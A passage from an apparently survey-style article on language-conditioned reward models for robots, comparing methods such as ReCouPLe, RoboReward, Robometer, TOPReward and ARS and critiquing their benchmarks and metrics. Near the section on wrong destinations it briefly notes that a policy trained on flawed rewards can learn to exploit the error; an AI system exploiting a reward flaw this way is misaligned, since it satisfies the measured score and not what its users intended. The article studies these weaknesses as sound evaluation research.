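In each scene, a robot moves one of two cubes, and the better trajectory is the one that moves the larger cube. The instruction already mentions size, for example "pick up larger cube to target sphere". After training, the researchers swap the cubes' colours. A further experiment uses background colour as the misleading cue instead of cube colour, and in training it correlates perfectly with the better trajectories. The table gives pairwise accuracy after the swap, averaged over tasks, and uses the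 strict version of ReCouPLe.

| Input and number of tasks | Separate model for each task | Shared model, instruction only | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of object properties, 2 tasks | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| List of object properties, 4 tasks | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Images, 2 tasks | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Images, 4 tasks | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Images, background colour, 2 tasks | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

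The shared model scored at least 0.87 on every cube task with the training colours. Its low scores on images after the swap were well below chance, so it preferred the wrong trajectory because of colour, even though the instruction included the word "larger".

The middle column also shows that conditioning on instructions can help. With images and four tasks, the shared model was right more than twice as often as the separate models, because a rule based on colour does not work across all the tasks. With object properties and four tasks, the shared model came within two points of ReCouPLe, so varied training tasks provided some of the same benefit as the reasons.

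How training uses the reasons also matters. Without the constraint on r⊥, accuracy in the first of these experiments fell from 0.87 to 0.73. Giving reasons for just a quarter of the comparisons, instead of all of them, lowered accuracy on the picking task only from 0.82 to 0.78. On a held-out instruction in another simulated environment, ReCouPLe scored 0.66 and the shared model 0.55, so the reasons helped but the reward was still often wrong. A program supplied all the reasons, and people's explanations would be less reliable.

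### Would more data be enough?

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues conclude that conditioning a reward on language is insufficient because the model overfits to spurious correlations. Their results support a narrower claim. LC-RL matched the masked model when it had enough demonstrations, so in that experiment the mask mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

Unrelated features can be correlated by accident, especially in a small training set. In a sample of n demonstrations, their correlation typically differs from zero by about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five demonstrations and 0.03 for a thousand. A small sample also makes it risky to learn from the data a mask that hides irrelevant features. *TransMASK* (2026), which learns masks for robot policies, warns that accidental correlations can lead it to keep irrelevant features. A mask based on the instruction avoids that problem.

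More data helps much less if the correlation comes from how people collect the data. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues increased the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 while keeping colour and size perfectly correlated. After the colour swap, the shared model's accuracy on the picking task rose only from 0.57 to 0.69, while ReCouPLe's rose from 0.73 to 0.91.

Large datasets can contain misleading correlations that no one put there deliberately. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models that took no instructions, using 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. The models ranked 93 to 98% of test pairs correctly, but policies trained on them succeeded in 1 to 60% of attempts, compared with 83 to 99% for policies trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, most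 training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the results when the arm had to reach for a target, but not in the feeding task. The feeding reward used a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, in the wrong way. Even a perfect relevance mask would have kept that input, so masks address only some of the errors that a misleading dataset can cause.

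Conditioning on instructions is therefore not enough when a spurious correlation holds across the whole dataset, and it is inefficient when the correlation arises by chance in a small sample. Both studies used small reward networks with a frozen text encoder, so their results don't establish how much the problem affects reward models that start from a large vision-language model.

### When the language model picks the wrong features

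If a mask marks an irrelevant number as relevant, the penalty doesn't apply and the network can still learn the spurious correlation. If it marks a relevant number as irrelevant, training pushes the reward away from what the user wants. With a soft mask, strong evidence in the demonstrations can overcome this second error, while a hard mask deletes the information. In the mug experiment, hard masks written by GPT-4o did badly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, but the soft version still did better than LC-RL.

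For clear commands about one feature, GPT-4o's only mistakes were marking irrelevant features as relevant. It missed no relevant ones, as the recall of 1.000 in the earlier table shows. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) similarly found that language models included many irrelevant features when asked to write rewards directly.

A mask also can't add a feature that is missing from the state. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tests this with a method that can add features, remove them or make them more general, for example by extending "distance to the laptop" to all electronics. A baseline that could only remove features from a long list got a perfect normalised reward of 1.00 when the task required only removal, but between 0.43 and 0.95 when it required other changes. GPT-4o was wrong about which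 features to remove in only 3.8% of trials, but these were simple grid worlds with every object's properties written out. According to the paper, a language model's common sense works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. Newer models may make fewer mistakes about common preferences, but they would still lack information about unusual ones that nobody has mentioned.

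Relevance can also change during a task. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a stove, which a robot can ignore when cold but should avoid when hot. A yes-or-no mask can mark both the stove's position and its temperature as relevant, but the network still has to learn how one affects the other. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues instead ask people to compare two states on a single feature, such as how well the robot respects its distance from the stove.

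Treating the language model's answer as uncertain can limit the damage. In a driving example from *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a user steers away from a puddle and a traffic cone and says "Stay away!" The language model marks both as relevant but assigns only moderate confidence, so the reward changes only a little. If the user instead says "Stay away from cones," the reward changes more, and only for the cone.

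The robot can also ask the user to clear up ambiguous demonstrations. If the distance to the laptop varies widely across demonstrations, the user may not care about it, or may have been concentrating on keeping the mug upright. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about and requests new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, this raised the normalised reward by 0.021, while new demonstrations without such an explanation lowered it by 0.018. The improvement depended on giving the named feature more weight when learning from the new demonstrations. When every condition used that weighting, the differences were no longer significant.

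All these methods use named features, but a camera image has no separate entry for "distance to the laptop" that a mask could switch off. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore learns a representation of video that suppresses visual changes unrelated to the task, and computes a language-conditioned reward from this representation. It reports that this reward trains better policies than earlier video-based rewards in two sets of simulated tasks. However, the learned representation is harder to check than a mask of 19 ones and zeros.

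## Robot reward models scored against labelled recordings

Outside simulation, researchers check robot reward models against labelled recordings. People can label how much of a task the robot completed, or researchers can use the time elapsed in a successful video as the label, which takes less work. Most of the models tested this way are large vision-language models that take a video and a written task and return a score for success or progress.

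### Similarity between a picture and a sentence

Early rewards of this kind needed no training on robot tasks. CLIP, a network that OpenAI released in 2021, gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. The similarity between a camera image o and an instruction g can then serve as the reward:

r(o, g) = φ(o)ᵀψ(g) / (‖φ(o)‖ ‖ψ(g)‖),

where φ and ψ are CLIP's encoders for images and text. Rocamonde and colleagues tried this in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). RoboCLIP (2023) compared the robot's behaviour with a demonstration, and LIV (2023) learned a space for robot control in which goals in words line up with goals in pictures.

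Zhang and colleagues regard similarity as a rough semantic guide rather than a calibrated measure of progress, and note that it often needs rescaling or a threshold before a robot can learn from it. A single image also leaves out what happened before, so a cup held just above a table looks much the same whether the robot is picking it up or putting it down.

Another weakness is that an object can match the instruction before the robot has done anything with it. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem when they scored videos by the probability a vision-language model assigned to the words of the instruction. This worked less well than asking the model whether the task was complete. They suspect that an apple anywhere in the video makes the word "apple" in "peel the apple" more probable, even if the robot hasn't peeled it.

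### A grade for the finished attempt

The RoboReward models of Lee and colleagues, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, take in a whole video and give it one grade:

| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements violated |
| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
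| 5 | Every requirement satisfied |

They chose the five-grade scale after training reward models in simulation on three types of label: success or failure, five grades of progress, and a continuous progress score. Policies trained on predicted progress did almost as well as those trained on the simulator's own reward, but policies trained on predicted success or failure did much worse. The continuous score had no clear advantage over the five grades, which people find easier to apply consistently.

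The 45,072 training examples come from two sources. Open X-Embodiment is a pool of about a million successful robot demonstrations, so each sampled video gets a grade of 5 when paired with its original instruction. Failures for this source come from the rewritten commands and shortened videos described earlier. To make the commands, a vision-language model describes the video, language models propose tasks that the video shows only partly completed or not completed at all, and a final automatic check rejects grades that don't fit the scale. The second source, RoboArena, contains real attempts by robot policies, many of them failures. People scored these attempts from 0 to 100. People also checked every example in the 2,831-video test set.

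This test set penalises a model for ignoring the instruction. Suppose one video appears with its own command (grade 5), a partly satisfied command (3) and an unrelated one (1). A model that ignores the command has to give the same grade each time. Its best choice is 3, which is wrong by an average of 1.33 grades. The benchmark uses this average distance from the correct grade, the mean absolute error, as its main measure. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including these:

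| Model | All sources | Open X-Embodiment | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.660 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.683 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 0.801 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.847 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 0.833 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.894 | 0.847 |

RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B trained further on the graded videos. This training lowered the error by 0.234 on Open X-Embodiment but by only 0.079 on RoboArena. As with the added negatives discussed earlier, the error fell most where the same procedure had produced the failures in both the training and test data.

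No task description appears in both the training and test sets, so the benchmark tests new instructions. It is a weaker test of new robots and scenes. Liang and colleagues point out that developers of earlier large reward models mostly tested them on held-out parts of the datasets they had trained on, with familiar arms, camera angles or scenes. On this benchmark, accuracy also varies widely between collections. RoboReward 8B has an error of 1.394 on recordings of a two-armed robot from the University of Tokyo, more than twice its average. Gemini 3 Pro's error ranges from 0.37 on one collection to 1.491 on another, so anyone who wants to use such a model on a particular robot should test it on that robot first.

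Lee and colleagues also checked whether lower error leads to better policies. In simulation, they trained policies on versions of a reward model saved at different stages of its training, as well as on the original model. Reward accuracy and policy performance had a correlation of 0.83. On a real arm, they compared two reward models on two new tasks, with 20 trials per task:

| Source of reward | Move toy monkey | Open drawer |
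|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had the higher benchmark error, 0.906, so the order agrees with the benchmark, but two models can easily fall in the right order by chance. The simulated result is stronger, but it mostly compares successive versions of one model, which probably improve in many ways at once. It doesn't show that average error would correctly rank reward models with different weaknesses.

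### Scores that rise with the clock

A grade at the end doesn't tell a robot which of its movements helped. Progress models give a score at every frame instead, and the usual check on them is value-order correlation (VOC). For a successful video with scores s₁, …, s_K at times t₁, …, t_K,

VOC = corr((s₁, …, s_K), (t₁, …, t_K)).

Chen and colleagues compute VOC with Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores, so it is 1 when the scores rise throughout and −1 when they fall throughout. Liang and colleagues use Pearson's correlation, which reaches 1 only if the scores rise in a straight line. Scores of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 at four equally spaced times have a Spearman correlation of 1 but a Pearson correlation of 0.82. Neither version needs human labels for each frame, so researchers can apply VOC to any collection of successful demonstrations.

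The formula contains no instruction, and a model can get a perfect result without using one. Suppose a robot has to "put the cup on the plate" and drops the cup along the way:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Reaches for cup | Holds cup | Drops cup | Holds cup again | Cup on plate |
| Correct progress | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clock model, any instruction | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

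The clock model outputs only how much of the video has passed. Its scores stay the same when the instruction is "put the spoon in the sink", and its VOC is 1. The correct scores have a VOC of only 0.76 with Pearson's correlation, or 0.74 with Spearman's, because they decrease when the cup falls. VOC therefore ranks the clock model, which ignores both the instruction and the accident, above a model that gives the correct scores.

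Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different group from Robometer's developers, tested 27 models and model variants on real videos in their survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. As a control, they also scored the videos using only elapsed time. This score had a value-order correlation (VOC) of 1.000, higher than any of the models.

Some methods make it harder for a model to estimate progress from elapsed time alone. GVL (Generative Value Learning) shuffles the video frames before asking a vision-language model how complete the task is in each. The model then has to work out the order from the pictures, but VOC (value-order correlation) still measures how well it recovers the order rather than how well it judges the task.

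### Comparing good attempts with bad ones

Robometer, from Liang and colleagues, predicts progress and success at each frame and also compares pairs of videos. The comparisons let it learn from a failed attempt as the worse video in a pair.

The training set, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. About 140,000 come from collections that mix good and bad attempts, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated. Robometer also trains on the pairs with different instructions described earlier, and on successful videos that run partly or wholly backwards. Each video is reduced to eight frames so that the model can't judge its quality by its length. In half of the pairs with different instructions, both videos come from the same dataset, which makes it harder for the model to pick the right one by recognising the laboratory.

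For testing, Liang and colleagues recorded several hundred attempts at three universities, in scenes that were new to every model they compared. Some of the robots were also new to Robometer. People labelled the attempts as failed, suboptimal or successful, and the researchers compared this order with the models' final scores using Kendall's τₐ:

τₐ = (C − D) / N,

where C is the number of pairs in the right order, D the number in the wrong order, and N the total number of pairs. Guessing gives about 0. Without ties, a τₐ of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

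They also trained versions of Robometer without some of its parts:

| Training | VOC | τₐ | Average success score minus failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed recordings | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

VOC hardly changes, while τₐ doubles. A developer who relied on VOC would have seen almost no benefit from the comparisons or the failures.

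RoboReward 8B had a VOC of 0.88 and a τₐ of 0.47 on the same recordings, and the 4B model had a τₐ of 0.50. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's smaller dataset, its τₐ was 0.55. The training method therefore accounts for some of Robometer's lead, and the larger dataset for the rest. The pretrained vision-language model matters even more, since a network without it had a τₐ of 0.01 when trained on the full dataset with the same objectives.

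Results were weaker on RoboFAC, a separate dataset of robot failures and corrections. Without further training, Robometer had a VOC of 0.652 and a τₐ of 0.436. The original Qwen3-VL model, after training on RoboFAC, had a higher VOC (0.727) but a τₐ of only 0.102. With the same training, Robometer reached a VOC of 0.884 and a τₐ of 0.802. Robometer is therefore a good starting point for a new setting, but it may need training on recordings from that setting before its rankings become reliable.

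τₐ compares attempts at the same task, so a reward model could get a high τₐ by scoring general competence and ignoring the instruction. Liang and colleagues test for this separately, using mismatched instructions.

### The probability of "True"

Chen and colleagues ask whether a vision-language model already contains a usable reward. Their method, TOPReward, gives the model the start of a video and a statement that the robot completes the instructed task. It then reads the probability that the model's next word would be "True":

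rₜ = log p("True" | video up to time t, instruction).

Repeating this with longer and longer portions of the video gives a progress curve. The model doesn't have to produce a number such as "60% complete", which Chen and colleagues suspect many open models do badly even when they can recognise what a video shows. The method doesn't change the model's weights, but its design did use some labels, because they chose "True" as the answer whose probability differed most between successful and failed recordings.

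If the probability of "True" rises from 1% to 60% during a successful attempt, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.5. In a failed attempt, the probability might rise from 0.1% to 1%, and the reward from −6.9 to −4.6. For progress curves, Chen and colleagues rescale the rewards in each video to run from 0 to 1. Both videos then end at 1, so the failed attempt's much lower final score is visible only in the original rewards.

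ManiRewardBench, the benchmark introduced with TOPReward, covers 130 real tasks on four robot platforms. One measure is value-order correlation (VOC), which is how closely a model's progress estimates follow the order of the frames. On the benchmark's 497 successful recordings, TOPReward with Qwen3-VL 8B had a VOC of 0.942, compared with 0.858 for Robometer and 0.316 for GVL with the same Qwen model. Annotators also marked when each part of a task began and ended, which gives a better reference than time alone. TOPReward's average error against those labels was 0.126 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Robometer's was 0.160. On 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, the VOC was 0.874 for TOPReward and 0.838 for Robometer.

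TOPReward's scores depend heavily on the choice of model and the formatting of the prompt. With another open model, Molmo2 8B, its VOC on ManiRewardBench was 0.619. Adding the formatting that chat programs normally put around a prompt reduced Qwen's average across three of the robot collections from 0.945 to 0.500.

Chen and colleagues also tested TOPReward on 150 successful and 129 failed recordings. They combined the change in the model's preference for "True" over "False" during the video with a direct yes-or-no question about the whole video. This gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.930 for Robometer's success output. The benchmark's successful recordings for this robot cover 22 tasks and its failed recordings cover 23, but only six tasks appear in both. Part of the separation may therefore come from differences between tasks, rather than from recognising success and failure in the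 same task.

### When another group runs the test

There are independent results for all three models. The last column for each measure in this table comes from the benchmark by Liang, Lin and colleagues, which uses recordings of learned policies on real robots.

| Model | VOC, Robometer's new scenes | VOC, ManiRewardBench | VOC, independent | τₐ, Robometer's new scenes | τₐ, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
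| Robometer 4B | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | – | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Robometer's VOC is similar in all three tests, while TOPReward's falls by more than half outside its developers' own evaluation. The difference between the two versions of the correlation can't explain this drop, because Chen and colleagues also obtained a Pearson correlation of 0.915 against their progress labels. Prompt formatting could have caused a drop this large, and the videos also differ, but nobody has established the cause. Until someone does, TOPReward's strong results are evidence that the method can work with a particular setup, but not that it works reliably.

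General-purpose models have also improved since Lee and colleagues compared RoboReward with the models of 2025. In the independent test, published in November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had a τₐ of 0.695 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.646 when they received each video's frames in order. Both ranked attempts better than the best of the specialised robot reward models, Flora-Rewarder, which had a τₐ of 0.572.

### Setbacks, hidden views and wrong destinations

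Each of the common evaluations can miss serious errors:

| Evaluation | What a good result shows | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Average error against human grades | Grades are usually close to people's | Errors on rare tasks, and when during the video the score changes |
| Value-order correlation | Scores rise during successful videos | Failures, setbacks and use of the instruction |
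| Ranking attempts at one task | Better attempts end with higher scores | Use of the instruction, which is the same throughout |
| Separating successes from failures | Successes usually score higher | Partial progress, and often the type of failure |
| Success of a trained policy | The reward helps that policy learn | Whether the reward itself is correct |

Zhang and colleagues add that a good evaluation should include videos that don't show enough to judge progress. A model that always gives a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low.

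Liang, Lin and colleagues built their benchmark to cover several of these gaps. It has 1,117 videos of five types of robot carrying out 52 tasks. Annotators marked when the robot completed or undid each part of a task. If a robot puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over, the correct progress score falls to zero.

The models were poor at detecting such falls. Robometer's score fell in 26% of the one-second intervals where the correct score fell. RoboReward 4B's fell in only 4%, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. TOPReward detected half of the falls, but only 11% of the falls it reported were real. Since about one change in ten was a fall, random guesses would have been right almost as often. When GPT-6.1 Sol received the whole sequence of frames, 74% of the falls it reported were real, but it still missed three quarters of the real falls.

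A model that does poorly at this can still be useful for choosing recordings. When Liang, Lin and colleagues ranked the attempts by RoboReward's final score, the share of fully completed attempts in the top tenth was about twice what a random selection would give. That helps with filtering training data, where a few mistakes may not matter, but a policy that learns from every change in the score needs much more accurate feedback.

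The benchmark also includes camera views that hide the decisive moment. Nearly every model was less accurate with these views, and none had an output for inconclusive footage. Extra cameras helped most of the models that have a separate input for each view.

Placing an object at the wrong destination tests more directly whether a model uses the instruction, because the grasp, movement and release can all look successful. General-purpose models noticed drops fairly well, but their scores fell only slightly more often after a wrong placement than at other times. The specialised models did better, with Robometer among the best, but none recognised more than half of the wrong placements. A policy trained on these rewards can learn to exploit the error, as CriticHack (2026) found for wrong-object failures.

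## Tests that pair a recording with the wrong instruction

A labelled recording usually comes with one instruction, g. Ranking a success τ₁ above a failure τ₂ means comparing the scores r(τ₁, g) and r(τ₂, g), but the two recordings may differ in many ways unrelated to g. An instruction swap compares r(τ, g₁) with r(τ, g₂) instead, so any change in the score must come from the instruction. The swap often needs no extra labelling, because a video of a robot lifting the cup is a success under "lift the cup" and a failure under "lift the plate".

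A single swap can still mislead. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to every score when the instruction mentions a cup. It scores the cup video higher under "lift the cup" than under "lift the plate", which looks right, but it does the same for a video of the plate. Scoring both videos under both instructions reveals the problem:

D = [r(τ_cup, cup) − r(τ_cup, plate)] − [r(τ_plate, cup) − r(τ_plate, plate)].

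D is zero for any model of the form f(τ) + h(g). D is positive only if the correct pairs have a higher total score than the incorrect pairs.

Chen and colleagues ran a larger version of this test with 20 instructions. They scored the end of each video under every instruction and put the results in a square table with the correct pairs on the diagonal. They then rescaled the rows and columns until each summed to one, which removes any factor that depends only on the video or only on the instruction. A model whose scores contained only such factors would average 0.05 on the diagonal. TOPReward, their own method, averaged 0.420, and Robometer averaged 0.149.

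These figures depend on the scale of the scores as well as their order. If every wrong instruction got the same score, Robometer's figure of 0.149 would mean that the right one scored 3.3 times as high. Robometer could therefore rank the right instruction first every time and still get a low figure. Squaring its scores would leave their order unchanged but raise the figure to about 0.37. The test therefore shows that both models use the instruction, but it is weaker evidence that TOPReward uses it better.

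### An unrelated task or the other object in view

How much a swap reveals depends on which wrong instruction is used. An unrelated instruction is easy to reject if it names an object that is not in the picture, as in the earlier example of another kitchen. A harder mismatch keeps the action but names another object in the scene. *CounterAlign* (2026), which trains robot policies on swapped instructions, selects instructions moderately similar to the original, because less similar ones are too easy to reject and more similar ones may still describe the video correctly.

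*TrustRoboReward* (2026) gives an example of the hard kind. The instruction is to put an onion into a big pot, but the robot moves an egg to the pot and leaves the onion on the table. The correct grade is 1 out of 5. RoboReward 4B gave a 4 and RoboReward 8B a 5, although Lee and colleagues had trained both models with rewritten commands to make their grades depend on the instruction. This is one case, chosen to illustrate a problem, but *CriticHack* (2026) found a similar pattern in Robometer. Robometer's scores fall sharply when the instruction is unrelated to the recording, but they do not reflect which drawer the instruction names.

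### Five hundred wrong-object pairs

Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, built a benchmark entirely from hard mismatches. In a simulator, a motion planner picks up one of two objects on a table and puts it in the right place. Each video appears once with the correct instruction and once with an instruction that names the other object. The benchmark has 500 such pairs covering 25 types of object, and the videos average about 32 frames. According to the simulator's records, the gripper never approaches the other object, so the correct progress under the wrong instruction is zero throughout.

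The benchmark has three main metrics. Value-order correlation measures how steadily the score rises under the correct instruction. The false progress suppression ratio is the share of the video's duration in which the score does not rise when the model is given the wrong instruction. The correct–mismatch progress gap is the average final score under the correct instruction minus the average peak score under the wrong one.

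For example, suppose a model scores five equally spaced frames 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 under the wrong instruction. The score rises in two of the four intervals, so the suppression ratio is 0.5. If the same video ends at 0.9 under the correct instruction, the gap is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

Hu and colleagues tested Robometer, TOPReward, three other trained reward models (LRM, R²VLM and SOLE-R1) and their own Agentic Reward System (ARS). The table also gives the share of time each score rises under the correct instruction. This share should be close to 1 because the planner makes progress at every step.

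| System | Value-order correlation | False progress suppression | Time rising, correct instruction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 0.983 | 0.240 | 0.978 | 0.366 |
| R²VLM | 0.916 | 0.184 | 0.791 | −0.050 |
| SOLE-R1 | 0.902 | 0.361 | 0.731 | 0.266 |
| LRM | 0.828 | 0.893 | 0.159 | 0.373 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.930 | 0.368 | 0.656 | 0.685 |
| ARS, Qwen3.6 27B | 0.995 | 0.918 | 0.908 | 0.904 |

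Robometer's scores are almost perfectly ordered under the correct instruction, but they also rise 76% of the time when the robot is moving the wrong object. Small fluctuations do not explain this, because the suppression ratio increased only to 0.306 when Hu and colleagues ignored every rise of 0.01 or less. Robometer's gap of 0.366 shows that it makes some use of the object's name. For example, if its final score under the correct instruction averages 0.9, its peak under the wrong one averages about 0.53. A robot trained on these scores would get less reward for moving the wrong object, but still a lot.

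A high suppression ratio can also be misleading. LRM has only 11 possible scores and rarely moves between them, so it suppresses false progress mostly by not registering any progress. R²VLM does worse on every measure that compares the two instructions. Its score rises slightly more often under the wrong instruction than under the correct one, and its average peak score under the wrong instruction is higher than its average final score under the correct one.

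TOPReward has a low suppression ratio but a large gap, because many of its false rises are tiny. Ignoring changes in probability of up to 0.0001 raises its suppression ratio from 0.368 to 0.853, but also halves the time in which the model registers real progress.

### How ARS improves on these scores

ARS uses a general-purpose vision-language model without training it to produce rewards. One agent chooses which frames of the video to examine and where to zoom in, then writes a timeline of events. A second agent, starting with a fresh context, checks each event against the frames and corrects the timeline. It then assigns progress based on the confirmed events, so a careful grasp of the wrong object should count as no progress.

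The same procedure can correct another model's scores. When Hu and colleagues gave ARS Robometer's progress curves, the suppression ratio rose from 0.240 to 0.915 and the gap from 0.366 to 0.891. These results are close to those of ARS alone, so they reflect ARS's own assessment more than any information in Robometer's curves.

Hu and colleagues took several steps to compare their own system fairly with its competitors. They checked whether each reward model had trained on data from the same simulator. Robometer had, and they found no evidence that ARS's model had, so any benefit from familiarity with the simulator would have gone to Robometer. They reported TOPReward's gap on the more favourable of two scales, as 0.685 instead of 0.190. They also released the code that generates the benchmark.

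Two differences still favour ARS. Its model has 27 billion parameters and Robometer's has 4 billion. With a different 4-billion-parameter model, ARS had a suppression ratio of 0.625 and a gap of 0.633, still well ahead of Robometer but far below its own main result. ARS can also use the end of the video when it scores the beginning. Robometer and TOPReward score each moment using only the frames up to that point, when it may not yet be clear which object the arm will pick up.

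The benchmark also provides little evidence that the two-agent design helps. Without the extra inspection and the verification, ARS had almost the same suppression ratio (0.915) and gap (0.895). A single prompt to the same 27-billion-parameter model gave a suppression ratio of 0.900, but a gap of only 0.354 and a value-order correlation of 0.637. Most of the suppression therefore seems to come from the underlying model, while working through the video in several steps makes the scores more useful.

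The full procedure mattered more on longer tasks. Hu and colleagues used the scores to select which parts of recorded attempts a policy should imitate. The policy succeeded in 57.9% of simulated attempts with full ARS, 45.4% without inspection and verification, and 44.2% when it imitated everything. Full ARS used about 25 model queries and nearly a million input tokens per recording, which is acceptable for sorting old recordings but makes it hard to reward a robot while it works.

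### Stopping early, doing too much and doing something else

An instruction can also match only part of a recording. In *ProgressCompass*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 15 examples in which the video shows less than the instruction asks for, more than it asks for, or something unrelated. They measured how far each model's scores were from the correct progress, on a scale from 0 to 100.

In the early-stop test, the researchers kept the instruction and cut the video short. If the instruction is to insert three tubes and the video ends after the first, the final score should be about 33. Every action in the video is correct, so a model has to compare the video with the whole instruction. TOPReward deviated from the expected score by 50.3, Robometer by 32.7 and ProgressCompass, the researchers' own system, by 7.3.

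The extra-steps test keeps the video but deletes steps from the instruction, which makes the instruction easier to satisfy, so the final score should be 100. ProgressCompass was the only system to reach 100. It deviated by 15.8, while the other models deviated by 24.0 to 40.2.

When the instruction comes from an unrelated domain, the correct score is zero throughout the recording. ProgressCompass never went above zero, while ProgressLM deviated by 25.4, TOPReward by 32.5 and Robo-Dopamine by 49.1. VLAC also had a deviation of zero, but its final score was −63.8 even with the correct instruction, so its result doesn't show that it detected the mismatch.

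TOPReward's results here partly reflect the scoring. Zhang and colleagues used its rescaled progress curves, which reach the maximum in every video, so even a rise in log-probability from −9.0 to −8.9 under an unrelated instruction becomes a rise from 0 to 100. Hu and colleagues avoided this by using one fixed scale for all videos. Zhang and colleagues also ran TOPReward with Molmo2 4B, although Chen and colleagues had found that a larger Molmo2 model did much worse than Qwen3-VL.

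The comparison with Robometer is fairer because ProgressCompass contains an unmodified copy of it. A 27-billion-parameter vision-language model breaks the instruction into steps and describes the current step and the visible change that would complete it. Robometer scores only the frames since that step began, against a sentence about that step alone. A second vision-language model checks whether the step is complete, and a controller moves to the next step only if it is.

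This helps most with tasks where similar frames occur at different stages, such as pressing a button eight times. On 120 recordings of such tasks, ProgressCompass reduced Robometer's average error from 25.4 to 9.3. The verifier depends heavily on the description of the expected change. Without it, the error was 17.5, and the system got stuck on a step in 40 recordings instead of 7.

Zhang and colleagues also gave Robometer the correct step and its exact start and end, which reduced the error to 4.9. They conclude that reward models estimate progress well once they have the right context, but much of this improvement comes from knowing where the step belongs in the task. The recordings have 4.6 steps on average, so each step covers about 22 points of progress. If progress rises evenly within a step, always guessing the middle of the step gives an average error of about 5.4. Robometer does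 only slightly better, and TOPReward, with an error of 6.7, does worse.

The mismatch tests show that the whole system responds to a changed instruction, but the vision-language models do much of the interpreting. So the system's success with unrelated instructions is not evidence that Robometer understands them. Fifteen examples are also too few to estimate how often the system or Robometer would fail.

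### Opposite actions under both instructions

Opening and closing a cupboard involve the same objects and similar movements, so a model can't tell them apart by detecting a cupboard. This makes them a good test of whether a reward depends on the verb. In *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of opposite actions to test AcTOL, a version of CLIP that they trained further on videos of people in kitchens. Its reward is the similarity between the current frame and the instruction.

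The AcTOL evaluation used three selected clips, each with two consecutive actions. In the first, AcTOL's reward for "open cupboard" rose until the cupboard was open and then fell as the next action began, while the rewards from two earlier methods, R3M and DecisionNCE, kept rising. In the other two clips, a person or a robot performed an action and then its opposite. AcTOL's reward rose and fell at the right times for the instruction, with opposite trends for the opposite actions, and none of the earlier methods did this. A reward that simply rose with time could not produce these curves.

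This is encouraging but limited evidence that a reward can follow the direction of an action. The researchers rescaled the curves before plotting them, so a tiny difference between two instructions could look large. Three clips are also too few to show how often the method works.

It is also unclear how the model learned the direction. The part of its training loss that involves language compares frames i and j using

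−|sim(vᵢ, l) − sim(vⱼ, l)|,

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the vectors for the frames, l is the vector for the instruction and sim is their cosine similarity. Training makes this difference smaller for frames that are close in time than for frames that are far apart. Because of the absolute value, a reward that falls throughout "open cupboard" satisfies the loss as well as one that rises. The correct direction probably comes from what CLIP had already learned about pictures and captions.

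Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning should not change the reward. Zhang and colleagues tested something related by rewording commands, for example to "Please open the microwave for me". Average success barely changed for policies that used AcTOL's features, but it fell by 11.6% for those that used LIV's and 2.1% for those that used DecisionNCE's. This test measured the policies rather than the reward, but the same rewording would be a useful control for any instruction swap.

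### Better negative examples

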